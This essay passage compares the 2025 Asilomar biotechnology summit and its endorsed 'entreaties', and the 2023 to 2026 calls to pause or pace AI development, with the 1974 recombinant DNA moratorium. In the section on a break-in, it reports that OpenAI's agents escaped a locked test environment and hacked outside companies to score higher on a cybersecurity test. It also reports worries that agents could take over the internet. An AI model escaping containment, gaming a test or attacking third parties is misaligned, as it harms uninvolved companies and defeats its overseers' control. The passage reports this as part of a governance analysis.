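Funders included the drug company Amgen and Schmidt Sciences, which Stevens and Newman describe as wanting to profit from a future "bioeconomy". The organisers said funders had no direct influence on the summit's design or aims. The organisers did name the funders, which was an improvement on 1975, when most participants did not know about Stanford's patent application.

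The organisers hoped for a varied group of guests, but a group with many nationalities and professions could still consist largely of people who want the technology to succeed. A participant writing for ISAAA AfriCenter felt privileged to be among "the few Africans" there. Naomi Kosmehl of the campaign group Save Our Seeds, who attended as one of the early-career group, writes in *The new "Spirit of Asilomar"* (2025) that most participants worked in biotechnology and that many of those born abroad had trained in the United States and stayed. She gives no figures, and her group is hostile to much of the industry.

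### From the summit to the entreaties

Many participants expected to produce joint statements. David Kong, one of them, recalls in *On Trust* that they had imagined perhaps calling for a ban on biological weapons research or agreeing to forgo work on mirror life. Participants worked in parallel groups and could move between them. According to Cobb, it soon became clear that they could not agree even on one position paper for each theme, so they wrote nearly thirty outline statements instead.

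The summit therefore closed without a joint statement. Participants spent the next three months drafting, revising and endorsing the texts, and on 2 June Campos announced that 27 had passed, as Rice University's *Biotechnology governance entreaties released, echoing legacy of 1975 recombinant DNA guidelines* reports. A text passed if at least 10% of the attendees, or about 30 people, agreed to be named as its authors or endorsers. Rice's library then published the texts that passed.

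The organisers called these texts "entreaties", and defined an entreaty as "an endorsed and earnest request for consideration". Cobb explains that they avoided the words "declaration" and "statement" so that people could sign without agreeing with every detail.

The results were very uneven, though each contribution counted as one entreaty. The texts on weapons, synthetic cells, mirror life and environmental release were fairly detailed, and the one on AI was the most detailed. Two on conservation, which included attempts to bring back extinct animals such as the woolly mammoth, mostly set out the arguments on each side and expressed hope that people would work together. *A Statement of Shared Stewardship* (Lee, Chen and Kong, 2025) presented a video from a workshop on Indigenous biotechnology. *On Trust* (Kong, 2025) was a personal reflection that concluded that the field needed trust more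 than anything else.

In August 2026 Yonatan Chemla and Christopher Voigt published an analysis of the whole collection in *Trends in Biotechnology*. As Making Science Public describes it, they sorted the entreaties into six groups: regulation, governance, release, data, research and community. They worked hard to reconcile positions that seemed to conflict, but accepted that some disagreement would remain. Such an analysis is useful, but a collection that needs one is harder to act on. In 1975 the NIH committee had a single text the day after the conference and could adopt it as interim rules. An official who wanted to act on the 2025 summit would first have to decide which of 27 texts to read, and then what to do where they conflicted.

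### Thirty signatures out of 300

The three Asilomar meetings that produced published texts had very different ways of deciding what counted as agreement.

| Meeting | What people decided on | Support | Opponents needed to block a text |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1975 | The whole statement, by a show of hands | No fixed threshold; about 5 of roughly 150 people opposed it | No fixed number |
| 2017 | Each principle separately, by survey | At least 90%, or 141 of 156 if everyone answered | 16 |
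| 2025 | Each entreaty separately, by signing it | At least 10%, or about 30 of 300 | No number was enough if 30 people signed |

Under the 2025 rule, thirty people could publish a text that the other 270 rejected. Suppose one group of thirty had written that nobody should ever release an engineered organism into the wild, and another that governments should lift every restriction on release. Both texts would have passed, even if the other 240 people supported neither. Two contradictory principles could hardly have passed in 2017, because if each had the support of 90% of the voters, at least 80% must have supported both.

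The 27 published entreaties needed at least 810 endorsements, an average of nearly three per attendee. Many people must therefore have signed several, although the rule did not require texts to share supporters.

The low threshold meant that drafters didn't have to weaken a text to get it approved. Under the 90% rule of 2017, adding a few definite requirements to a popular principle could easily cause it to fail. In 2025, a drafter could have kept those requirements even if most participants objected to them. This helps to explain why the summit produced a long and fairly technical entreaty on AI, while the 2017 conference produced sentence-length principles.

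People also had far more time to think than in 1975, when participants voted by a show of hands just before lunch and Cohen protested that he had not seen the wording. In 2025, people signed a finished document after weeks of online discussion, so their signatures are better evidence of what they thought than the 1975 vote was.

The signatures on an entreaty are not evidence of what everyone else thought. People who did not sign may have disagreed, had no opinion, or not read it. The rule recorded only supporters, which is strange for a process that was supposed to make room for dissent. Historians know the names of five people who opposed the 1975 statement, but they will not find a similar list for any of the 27 entreaties unless someone kept one.

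The rule also obscured where participants agreed. Jon Cohen reported in *Science*, in an article Wain-Hobson quotes at length in *Spineless. Again*, that there was broad support for drawing red lines around biological weapons and mirror life, but no consensus on AI, synthetic cells, research on dangerous pathogens or engineered bacteria on farms. The organisers could have asked the whole summit to vote on the two subjects where agreement seemed possible. Instead, a condemnation of biological weapons that nearly everyone might have supported was archived on the same terms as a text that needed only thirty names.

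### The entreaty on AI

"Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Biotechnology" had 21 authors. Yana Bromberg of Emory University, Michael Imperiale of the University of Michigan and Russ Altman, a Stanford bioengineer, chaired the AI theme and led the writing. Eric Horvitz, who had co-chaired the 2009 panel on AI at Asilomar, was another author. More than 100 researchers endorsed the entreaty, according to Bloomfield, Black and colleagues (2026) in *Biological data governance in an age of AI*. That was more than three times the minimum but only about a third of the attendees.

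Participants at first disagreed widely about AI. Bromberg told *Science* that some people were "super rosy" about it and others thought "we're going to blow up the world". Kosmehl met researchers who considered AI mere hype, others who already used it but worried that criminals would abuse their tools, and a few who opposed any regulation. The organisers had planned four working groups on AI, but only two took place. Altman doubted that AI would help anyone make a biological weapon, because there were "way easier ways to wreak havoc", yet he helped to lead an entreaty that warned of that danger. This is not necessarily inconsistent, since many of the biologists who accepted precautions in 1975 may also have thought the danger unlikely.

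In the abstract of *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Biotechnology*, Bromberg expects AI to speed up discoveries in medicine and industry enormously, and also to make accidents and deliberate misuse more likely. She says nobody has yet developed, or adequately tested, many of the safeguards that experts recommend. She wants regulations and incentives as well as technical solutions, and wants countries to harmonise their rules.

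Vicky Yao of Rice helped run the working group on governance, which agreed that rules should differ for each stage of the work: accessing data, developing an algorithm, making a molecule, and using the result. The entreaty's proposals follow roughly the same sequence.

At the data stage, the authors proposed "data access levels" inspired by biosafety levels, the laboratory safety grades that grew out of the 1975 conference. Kosmehl heard participants discuss a scale from open access to strictly licensed use. A student might download most data freely, for example, but would have to prove their identity and explain their project before using anything sensitive. Rice University describes the levels as a way of ranking AI models by risk. This is slightly different, since a dangerous model and the data behind it may be held by different people.

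The comparison with biosafety levels is weak because a file that gets out can be copied indefinitely, whereas low air pressure can keep a bacterium in a room, and a bacterium that gets out may die. The authors recognised that levels would not be enough and suggested adding encryption, credential checks, hidden watermarks, and warnings about users whose behaviour raised concerns.

Another proposal concerned companies that make DNA and other biological molecules to order. A harmful design on a computer cannot infect anyone until somebody makes the molecule, so the order is a natural place to check. Under the proposal, screening would be "AI-resilient", meaning that it would recognise dangerous designs even if they were new. Orders would also be logged confidentially under a procedure called "selective revelation", which would presumably let investigators see particular entries without exposing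 every customer's research.

This is the most practical of the proposals because it gives an identifiable company a specific task at a physical checkpoint, much as the 1975 rules did for laboratories. Its supporters include Sam Altman, Dario Amodei and Mustafa Suleyman, who joined more than fifty others in urging the US Congress to introduce safeguards for synthetic DNA, in a letter described in MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *OpenAI, Anthropic & Microsoft CEOs Call for Stricter Laws Against AI Biothreats*. Nothing suggests that they got the idea from the summit, since biosecurity specialists had recommended screening before 2025.

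The final recommendation was that developers build safeguards into AI tools to make harmful outputs less likely and easier to trace. Participants in the data group cited Evo 2, a model of genetic sequences. Its developers had withheld some sensitive data as a precaution, but an outside user undid the precaution within a month. The participants concluded that a developer's good intentions are not enough without shared, enforced rules. The case is a good argument for controlling access, and it casts some doubt on built-in safeguards in any tool that people can download and alter.

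The entreaty presented all of this as "considerations for action". The 1975 statement had set out precautions for each kind of experiment, but the entreaty gave researchers only the idea of levels. A detailed proposal for what belonged in each level came a year later.

### Trust, and the missing subjects

Before the summit ended, 49 organisations and 41 individuals had signed an open statement challenging the legitimacy of any conclusions it might reach, the Center for Genetics and Society (2025) reported. The signatories objected to scientists and their guests deciding how to regulate, restrict or prohibit technologies that could threaten everyone. They wanted an open debate involving all parts of society, and described the summit as "a closed-door event of screened participants geared towards those who stand to gain".

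The first half of that description is accurate. Several critical scientists applied to attend but did not get in. The endorsement rule made this worse, because only attendees counted towards the 10%, and outsiders could not support an entreaty or register an objection. The second half is harder to judge, since the organisers did admit some critics, including Kosmehl, who published a scathing account three months later.

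Kosmehl had expected participants to draw lessons from fifty years of biotechnology, but she found that the main topic was the public's lack of trust in the field. Some working groups ended up discussing how to lobby ministers with success stories. The younger researchers preferred to talk about community laboratories and a fairer sharing of benefits, but according to Kosmehl neither group asked why people had lost trust. One scientist told her, "I don't want to be governed." When somebody suggested turning down money from DARPA, the US military's research agency, to avoid helping make weapons, people laughed politely, and one replied that they would then have no projects left.

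She also watched a proposal soften in the group on environmental release. It began as a scheme of "environmental safety levels" that would separate managed places, such as farms, from wild ones. By the last day, some participants wanted to drop "safety" from the name because they thought the scheme should also reflect the benefits of release.

These are one campaigner's impressions, and most of the people she quotes are anonymous. But participants who enjoyed the summit also talked about trust afterward. Kong made it the subject of his entreaty. Abugu (2025), another of the early-career group, called the experience a profound shift in her thinking and wrote that earning trust would take openness and room for dissent, not just public relations. The accounts agree that people were talking about trust, but disagree about whether the scientists wanted to deserve the public's trust or merely to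 have it. Hurlbut's complaint about 1975, that scientists treated public reaction as one of the hazards, would apply only to those who merely wanted to have it.

The political background had also changed. As Kosmehl points out, the new US government seemed unlikely to regulate much in this field. It was also cutting science budgets. Paul Friedrichs, who had run the White House pandemic office under President Biden, asked people drafting statements to "highlight the promise of these technologies". Fear of regulation had once given biologists a reason to restrain themselves, but with their funding at risk they now had a reason to promote their work.

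Cobb enjoyed the summit and thought well of its organisers, but lists several serious subjects that participants barely discussed. One was human genetic engineering, which the 1975 organisers had also left out. Stevens and Newman had noticed beforehand that it was missing from the programme. An entreaty on the subject did appear, but Bossu (2025), in *The Asilomar 2025 conference, a pipe dream*, dismisses the entreaty as empty because it only calls for an international debate. Cobb also heard no discussion of gene drives, genetic changes that spread themselves through a wild population and might wipe out malaria-carrying mosquitoes in a region.

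The third gap was gain-of-function research, in which virologists alter viruses to learn how dangerous they might become. The organisers had put the subject in the programme, but participants neglected it. Cobb suggests this was because the summit concentrated on technologies with commercial uses. Simon Wain-Hobson, a long-standing opponent of the research, thinks participants found the subject too controversial to discuss. He contrasts their silence with their firm agreement about mirror life, which may be a decade away.

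His contrast is fair, but it can also count in the summit's favour. Katja Grace found that the biologists of 1975 had spent almost no time on dangers more than a few years off. In 2025 scientists discussed mirror life, a danger that nobody can yet create. Kate Adamala, a synthetic biologist who attended, had already joined colleagues in calling for a moratorium on it. Scientists can give up an experiment more easily before anyone's career or company depends on it, which is a good reason to start early. But much of the work on mirror life had happened before the summit, and the example does not show that a gathering like this one can restrain research already under way.

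Others were disappointed. Richard Roberts, a Nobel laureate who had attended the 1975 conference, admired it but told *Science* that he had not seen "a really clear agenda" this time. Joff Silberg, a Rice biologist, admitted that some participants were frustrated, but thought of the summit as "the first leg of a relay race".

### Promises and requests

Brigitte Nerlich, who writes the blog Making Science Public, thinks the trouble lies in the kind of text the participants chose to write. She draws on the philosophers J. L. Austin and John Searle, who argued that people use speech to act as well as to describe things. A promise, which Searle classed as a commissive, commits the speaker to do something. A request or an order, which he classed as a directive, is an attempt to get someone else to do something. A declaration changes the situation as soon as someone with the right authority utters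 it, as when a chair says that a meeting is adjourned.

Nerlich argues that the scientists in 1975 promised to proceed only with containment, and that NIH could then turn this promise into something close to a declaration, with rules for the whole field. The 27 entreaties, in her view, are only requests. Nobody who signs one "has bound themselves to anything", so NIH and the World Health Organization have nothing to adopt. Signing may look responsible, but it leaves the responsibility to someone else. She admits that a group expressing different views may be more honest than one claiming consensus, but thinks it is also harder to hold to account.

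Her distinction is useful, and her account of the difference between the two meetings is mostly right. But the early history does not support her claim that a request gives regulators nothing to adopt. The 1974 moratorium letter consisted largely of requests, and both the scientists and NIH did what its signatories asked. Those requests worked because they were specific and the people who received them could carry them out. It also helped that some signatories were stopping their own experiments.

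A vague promise doesn't help a regulator much either. Bossu quotes an entreaty on dangerous research which states that some experiments are too risky to undertake, and that there should be "red lines" that "science practitioners will not cross". This is very nearly a commitment, and Nerlich's argument does not account for it. But it leaves the lines to be defined later, so a scientist could sign it and carry on with any experiment. NIH took a list of experiments and precautions from the 1975 statement, and it could have used the same list if the scientists had phrased every item as a suggestion.

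A later proposal about AI and biological data is a fairer test of Nerlich's argument. In February 2026 twelve researchers, four of whom had joined the AI entreaty, set out to expand its idea of data access levels. In *Science*, Bloomfield and colleagues urged governments and research funders to restrict access to a narrow set of data about disease-causing organisms and leave nearly everything else open. *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern*, by an overlapping group (Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues, 2026), described five levels. The lowest would have no restrictions and hold the vast majority of biological data, and the highest would require officials to screen users in advance.

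Their suggestions for running the system read like corrections to the 1976 guidelines. The new rules would bind everyone, including private companies, which the old ones had missed. The group thought a funder such as NIH was too close to researchers to be a neutral judge, and wanted Congress to create an independent board with experts in law, ethics, biology and AI. Scientists would get decisions by a fixed deadline and could appeal. The group said current policies on dangerous research are often unclear, and wanted rules that researchers could apply without guessing. If Congress was slow, NIH could write a first version, as it had in the 1970s, but the group considered self-regulation throughout "likely inappropriate" for this kind of risk.

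Within a year, then, a request had led to something a legislature could adopt. *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (2026), from NTI, a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats, had also proposed levels of access the month before, for the AI tools themselves. Nerlich is right that the entreaty alone could not have become a regulation, but she is too pessimistic in suggesting that entreaties lead nowhere.

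Because the five levels were defined in detail, people could immediately dispute them, which they could not have done with an appeal that left the levels undefined. *Would data access controls have slowed the COVID-19 response?* (2026) raises the possibility that the levels would have restricted much of the early research on the virus just when scientists everywhere needed it. Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues had already suggested lifting the restrictions for any organism causing a serious outbreak. That would help once officials had recognised the outbreak, but the first few weeks could still be a problem. The biologists of 1975 had the same kind of argument about particular experiments.

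The organisers' case for open disagreement is also stronger than Nerlich allows. Cobb rightly calls the entreaties "beginnings, not conclusions". With 300 people and five themes, a single statement would have been either vague or dishonest. The 1975 meeting was less unanimous than it appeared, since some participants later said they had been afraid to speak. If the organisers had required 90% support in 2025, the AI entreaty would probably have failed or been reduced to a platitude, and there might have been nothing to expand a year later.

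But this argument for letting people disagree does not require them to avoid commitments. Thirty people who run laboratories could have promised not to build mirror life themselves, without asking the other 270 to agree. Companies that sell DNA could have promised to screen every order. A promise by thirty named people is narrower than one by a whole field, but a reporter could check in five years whether they had kept it. The endorsers of the AI entreaty have made no promise that anyone could check in this way, so Nerlich's criticism about accountability stands.

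## 2023 to 2026: calls to pause or slow AI, compared with the 1974 moratorium

The scientists who signed the 1974 moratorium letter stopped some of their own experiments before anyone had agreed on safety rules. AI researchers later reused the location and name of the conference that followed, but the 23 principles they approved in 2017 did not include a request to stop work. The Future of Life Institute (FLI), which ran the 2017 conference, called for a pause in 2023. By 2026 the heads of several leading AI companies were asking governments to slow their companies down.

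### FLI's six-month pause

On 22 March 2023, the Future of Life Institute published *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, an open letter calling on every AI laboratory to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. OpenAI had released GPT-4, then the strongest public model, eight days earlier. If the laboratories could not arrange the pause quickly, the institute wanted governments to impose a moratorium.

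FLI wanted the laboratories to use the pause to write shared safety protocols with outside experts. The protocols had to make AI systems safe "beyond a reasonable doubt", which is almost the same test that the Cambridge review board applied to recombinant DNA in 1976. The board let the research go ahead, so the standard does not have to amount to a ban. But detailed NIH guidelines already covered the experiments the board was judging, and there was no equivalent for AI.

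FLI used the Asilomar AI Principles to justify its call for a pause. It cited principle 20, under which people should plan for advanced AI with care and resources that match its importance, and wrote that "this level of planning and management is not happening". This was reasonable, since some heads of laboratories had signed the principles. But principle 20 gives no measure of how much planning is enough, so a laboratory could reply that its planning was already sufficient.

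A few days later, the Future of Life Institute cited the 1975 conference as its precedent in *FAQs about FLI’s Open Letter* (2023). It wrote, imprecisely, that scientists had halted experiments using recombinant DNA, whereas the 1974 letter had asked them to defer only two types of experiment. The open letter does not mention recombinant DNA. Its footnote on past pauses lists human cloning, heritable changes to human genes, gain-of-function research and eugenics. These are worse examples, since a Chinese scientist had edited babies' genomes in 2018 despite the rules, and governments gave up eugenics only after sterilising many thousands of people.

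FLI's 2023 letter has 31,810 signatures, against eleven on the 1974 letter. The eleven carried more weight because several of them were doing or planning the experiments they proposed to pause. FLI's staff wrote the 2023 letter after consulting Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and the heads of several campaign groups, and the other signatories learned of it only when FLI asked them to sign. According to FLI, only a "very small pool of actors" could train a system stronger than GPT-4, so nearly all the signatories were asking someone else to stop. Some mainly hoped to alert the public or get regulators to act faster.

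People also maliciously added false names to FLI's list of signatories. According to PC Gamer's *That Musk-signed open letter calling for a pause on AI development*, these included the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, and Yann LeCun of Meta. PC Gamer also reported that Elon Musk's foundation had been FLI's largest listed donor in 2021, giving about €3.5 million. Musk had co-founded OpenAI and left on bad terms, so his signature could be read as public-spirited or as an attempt to hold back a rival.

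A laboratory that wanted to comply would have struggled to tell which systems the pause covered. FLI suggested measuring a system's power by the amount of computation used to train it, but gave no figure. OpenAI had not published the figure for GPT-4, so its competitors could only guess. In 1974, by contrast, a biologist could easily tell that that year's letter covered splicing tumour-virus DNA into a plasmid.

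### Critics of the pause, and what the laboratories did

On 31 March 2023 Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell published a reply to FLI, which had cited their 2021 paper on the dangers of large language models as evidence of the risks from AI with "human-competitive intelligence". They did not think these systems had such intelligence, and they resented FLI's use of their work. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, reports that they accused FLI of "fearmongering and AI hype" and said that hypothetical scenarios distracted people from surveillance and the exploitation of workers.

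The DAIR Institute's *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots* blames AI's harms on "the acts of people and corporations deploying automated systems". It recommends that regulators concentrate on transparency, accountability and working conditions. FLI answered in its FAQ that it cared about present harms as well as future ones, and that governments could deal with both.

FLI was right about that in principle, but its main request would not have helped the people the critics had in mind. The pause covered only future systems, so a company could have kept using AI to watch its workers. The critics were less fair about the letter as a whole, because FLI also asked about propaganda and lost jobs and called for companies to be liable for harm. Their description of the larger dangers as hypothetical is also less convincing now, given what OpenAI's systems did in 2026.

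No leading laboratory announced a pause, and no government imposed a moratorium. Fortune (2023) reported that a week after the date on the letter, OpenAI, Microsoft and Google had not commented. In April Sam Altman said that OpenAI was not yet training GPT-5, but the company had set that timetable itself, not in response to FLI. In May Google announced that it was training a new model, Gemini, which it later said beat GPT-4 on most standard tests. In July Musk, who had signed the letter, announced his own AI company, xAI.

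FLI had foreseen the main obstacle, writing in the FAQ that the laboratories would probably like a pause but felt pressure to keep up. It said a public commitment by all of them would remove that pressure. This was sensible, but each laboratory would still have needed to believe that the others would keep the commitment. FLI called for a "verifiable" pause but did not explain how to verify it.

In a 2025 statement, which has 134,015 signatures, FLI instead called for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be safe and the public strongly supports it. Ending a halt when the problem is solved makes more sense than ending it after six months, and is closer to what the biologists intended in 1974. However, FLI did not specify how many scientists must agree or how to measure public support.

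### A break-in and a letter from employees

On 21 July 2026 OpenAI revealed that its AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own, had escaped from a locked test environment and hacked at least two outside companies, Hugging Face and Modal Labs, to try to score higher on a cybersecurity test. Altman called it the first security breach he had felt "viscerally". He also said it had forced OpenAI to pause its own model training, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). A leading laboratory had thus stopped training for safety reasons, but only after an accident, whereas the biologists in 1974 stopped when nobody had been hurt and there was no data showing that anyone would be.

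A week after OpenAI's announcement, employees of AI companies published an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". It had 1,134 signatories on the first day, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026), and more than 1,200 by the next day, according to Nolan's *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (2026). The signatories worked at Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and several smaller laboratories, and included Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive.

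Unlike most of FLI's signatories, these people worked for the companies that would have to slow down. They asked the US government to help build the tools for slowing AI development if that ever became necessary, but they did not propose that anyone slow down yet. OpenAI endorsed the letter as a company, and it too referred to a need that might arise "at some point in the future", in a statement quoted in Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*.

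The closest match from the 1970s is therefore the 1973 letter from Maxine Singer and Dieter Söll, which led to the moratorium a year later but left everyone free to keep working in the meantime. The employees had less power than the biologists to stop the work themselves. An engineer at Google cannot cancel a training run the way Paul Berg could cancel an experiment in his own laboratory, although Amodei was one of the few signatories who had that power.

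### From Amodei's first essay to the White House accord

Amodei (2026), in the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September, gave two reasons for slowing down. The first was that AI had been improving much faster since about that summer, because companies were using it to build the next generation of AI. The second was the break-in, which alarmed him. He thought that within six to twelve months a more capable group of agents might be able to take over the entire internet. He used "pacing" to mean giving companies enough time to make each system safe and letting outsiders confirm that they had, and said it did not mean halting training.

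He proposed three steps. First, each company would give outside evaluators about as much access as its own employees have, which Anthropic immediately committed to do. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the speed of progress. Some of this would need government support because it raised legal problems, presumably under antitrust law. Third, democratic governments would try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones.

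Amodei thought FLI's proposed pause had "made little sense" in 2023 because nobody could have used the time well. Models then were too weak to deceive anyone or carry out cyberattacks, so studying them to learn about dangerous AI would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria.

Amodei has a point about technical research. The biologists made good use of their pause partly because they already had the bacteria they needed to weaken. But much of what FLI wanted in 2023 did not depend on having stronger models. It asked for regulators with expertise in AI, a system of audits, and a way to track large concentrations of computing power. More than three years later, Amodei was also asking for audits and a qualified government agency, and by then the companies were already using AI to speed up AI research. Six months would not have been enough to set all this up, as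 FLI admitted, but it would have been a start.

Altman agreed with Amodei's essay within hours, and Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind supported its general direction. The wider industry was split, according to the Associated Press' *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* (2026). PBS News' *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (2026) reported that neither President Trump nor Congress was in a hurry to act. Trump thought the companies could police themselves, according to Figueroa Hernandez's *Trump thinks AI companies can self-police* (2026).

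On 29 September the companies signed a voluntary agreement, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) says the accord advocated steps similar to Anthropic's commitment to outside evaluators. Because the accord is voluntary, a company can sign it without delaying any models.

### Six weeks, or two to three days

In his second essay, published on 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training, in which a model learns from an enormous amount of data. Anthropic had decided that it needed better alignment and better protection against theft of the model. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the decision.

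He called the delay "very substantial" in a race where leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes the passage. A commenter there, Roger Dearnaley, pointed out that Anthropic was also moving many researchers from improving its models to safety work.

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, thought the six-week delay would achieve very little. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, reports that the group's modelling shows the delay postponing dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, though he thinks this is slightly too low. The main reason seems to be that Anthropic did not stop its research and development. Its staff can use the six weeks to improve their methods, so a run that starts in January may produce a better model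 than a November run would have.

Both men could be right, because Amodei compares the delay with the gap between competitors, while Lifland considers how much it postpones dangerous AI. A delay can badly hurt a company's competitive position while hardly changing when dangerous AI arrives, which is discouraging for anyone relying on companies to slow down one at a time. The six weeks may still be worthwhile if Anthropic uses them to make the model safer or harder to steal, since the estimate covers only timing.

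Lifland's group was more impressed by another Anthropic commitment. As an experiment, the company will wait 14 days before using a new model in research on more capable AI. The group estimates that if this continued throughout the period of fastest progress, it would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four. The 14-day wait would have a larger effect than the six weeks because it repeats with every new model.

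### A number for principle 22

Most of Amodei's second essay concerns legislation. He wants companies to assess the risks of their models, submit to outside testing and admit evaluators. He also wants the government to have the power to block dangerous training and releases, and he proposes a "speed limit" on AI that improves AI. Principle 22 addressed the same subject in 2017, but it covered only systems "designed" to improve themselves and left companies to choose the controls.

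Amodei argues that AI self-improvement is a matter of degree. Companies have used AI for years to write code that filters data, which worries nobody. At the other extreme, an AI system might build its successor, which would build another, with no human understanding any of it. He suggests drawing a line between the two with a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days, during which a company could not use a much more capable new model to improve later ones.

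If a company finished such a model on 1 March, a 60-day rule would let its engineers sell and test it, but they could not use it to write training code for the next model until 30 April. In the meantime, they could use the old model. An evaluator with access to the company's records could check the dates, and would not have to decide whether anyone had "designed" the model to improve itself. Such a rule is much closer to the rules biologists wrote in 1975 than anything in the Asilomar AI Principles is.

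The wait applies only to models with "significantly greater capabilities", so a company could release ten small improvements and argue that none of them was significant. Lifland's group estimates that a 60- to 90-day wait would delay fully automated AI research by about two months, but it generously assumes that the rule covers every small improvement.

The group would rather cap the computing power that companies use for AI research than block models that become more capable without becoming safer. A regulator can measure computing power, but people will keep arguing about whether a model is safe enough. Lifland still thinks the government should be able to block models, because he trusts companies even less than the government to weigh the risks of their own work.

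### The charge of regulatory capture

VandeHei and Allen (2026) report in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* that other heads of AI companies asked for limits on the same day as Amodei or soon after. Altman and his OpenAI co-founder Greg Brockman wanted a shared limit on how far AI may surpass human intelligence, and wanted laboratories to prove that their safeguards work before passing each threshold. Hassabis supported the British prime minister's call for a global agreement that humans must always control AI. Mustafa Suleyman, now at Microsoft, said there was "no path forward without regulation". Amodei, Altman, Hassabis and Suleyman had all been at Asilomar in 2017.

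David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council on science and technology, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning that big companies were asking for rules that would protect them from smaller ones. He argued that audits and evaluators are fixed costs. If they cost $20 million a year, they would take 0.1% of a company's $20 billion in revenue but half of a start-up's $40 million. He also thought the plan could not work for the many small models that businesses adapt for their own use.

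The arithmetic is sound, but it matters only if start-ups have to pay. Amodei confined his proposals to the most advanced models, so a firm adapting a small model for an insurance company would pay nothing. VandeHei and Allen note that safety advocates also worry about small models, especially ones that people can download and alter. If Congress extended the rules to small models, Sacks's objection would be much stronger.

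Some of Amodei's other positions are hard to reconcile with the charge. A company trying to protect itself would normally want a single federal law that overrides stricter state laws and shields it from lawsuits. Amodei opposes both in passages quoted in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026). He wants states to be free to go further in most areas, and says that obeying AI regulations should not protect a company that fails to take reasonable care. This is the ordinary negligence standard, which is less demanding for companies than the strict liability that also alarmed the biologists at Asilomar.

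Anthropic would still gain something from the rules, because the rules would also slow its rivals. The biologists had mixed motives too. Stanley Cohen signed the moratorium letter partly to protect plasmid research, a month after describing an invention for Stanford to patent. His interest was a good reason to examine the moratorium's terms, but it did not make them wrong. The same is true of Anthropic's interest in Amodei's proposals.

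### Appeals for another Asilomar

The debate over slowing AI has revived a little interest in the 1975 conference. On 5 October 2026, Newsday's *Musings* (2026) carried a letter from Michael Hadjiargyrou of Centerport, New York, who wanted AI companies and scientists to hold a similar meeting and model their safety rules on the 1975 principles. He did not mention the 2009 panel or the 2017 conference, where AI researchers had already tried something similar. He also left out the moratorium, without which the biologists would have had much less reason to agree.

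Two months later the newspaper ran *AI race needs human judgment and restraint* (Dobie, 2026), a column on the companies' appeals for regulation. Dobie looks for precedents in the 1955 manifesto against nuclear weapons by Bertrand Russell and Albert Einstein, the United Nations charter, Rachel Carson's *Silent Spring* and a remark by Benjamin Franklin, but not in recombinant DNA. He writes that people who present a threat rarely ask anyone to stop them. The moratorium letter is one of the best examples of people doing so. It would also have strengthened his main complaint, that AI leaders admit the danger but will not stop unless everyone does, because Berg had shelved his own experiment more than two years before he asked anyone else to wait.

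### 1974, 2023 and 2026 compared

The 2026 requests varied so much that the table lists two of them: the delay Anthropic imposed on itself and the waiting period Amodei wants Congress to impose on everyone.

| | 1974 moratorium | 2023 pause letter | Anthropic's delay, 2026 | Proposed waiting period, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who asked | Eleven scientists, several of them in the field | FLI, and eventually 31,810 signatories | Anthropic | Amodei |
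| Who had to stop | Scientists everywhere | All AI laboratories | Anthropic only | Leading AI companies under US law |
| Which work | Two types of experiment | Training systems stronger than GPT-4 | Pretraining one model | Using a much stronger new model to improve later ones |
| For how long | No fixed term; about seven months in practice | At least six months | At least six weeks | 60 to 90 days for each model at first |
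| What would end it | Better knowledge of the hazards, or adequate containment | The end of the period, with shared safety protocols in place | Better security and alignment, as judged by Anthropic | The end of the period, unless an agency extended it |
| Who could enforce it | Nobody, though NIH funded most of the work | Nobody, unless governments stepped in | Nobody | A government agency |
| Did people comply? | Yes, as far as anyone knows | No | Under way in early December | Not in force; Anthropic is trying 14 days |

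Biologists observed the 1974 moratorium even though nobody could enforce it and they were competing for prizes and, soon, for the insulin market. Neither a lack of enforcement nor competition can therefore explain by itself why the 2023 pause failed.

A better explanation is that biologists found it hard to profit from cheating. An academic scientist who did a forbidden experiment could not publish it without confessing, and an unpublished result was worth little. The San Francisco laboratory that used an uncertified plasmid in 1977 destroyed its clones. An AI company can train a model in secret and use it to write code or design the next model without publishing anything, and its rivals may never find out. VandeHei and Allen report that many employees of OpenAI and Anthropic believe their companies' strongest internal models are too dangerous to release, so outsiders already cannot judge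 the companies' progress by the products they sell.

Amodei's embedded evaluators are meant to solve this problem, and they are probably the most useful idea of 2026. If every leading company had them, each could be somewhat confident that the others were keeping their promises. Anthropic has begun working with evaluators, but having them at one company gives its rivals little reassurance and doesn't help Anthropic know whether its rivals are keeping their promises.

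The biologists also needed to reach an agreement before they could resume work, but in 2023 a laboratory could ignore the letter and keep training models.

Competition limits how long a company will hold back alone. For example, a company with a twelve-week lead could delay its next model by six weeks and stay ahead, but a second such delay would erase its lead and a third would put it behind. By then the company may decide it can do more good by staying in front, which is roughly Anthropic's case for being in the race. Amodei hopes a leading company can get others to adopt better practices. Mowshowitz objects that the same company also draws them towards superintelligence, and that its safety practices are not good enough to make this worthwhile.

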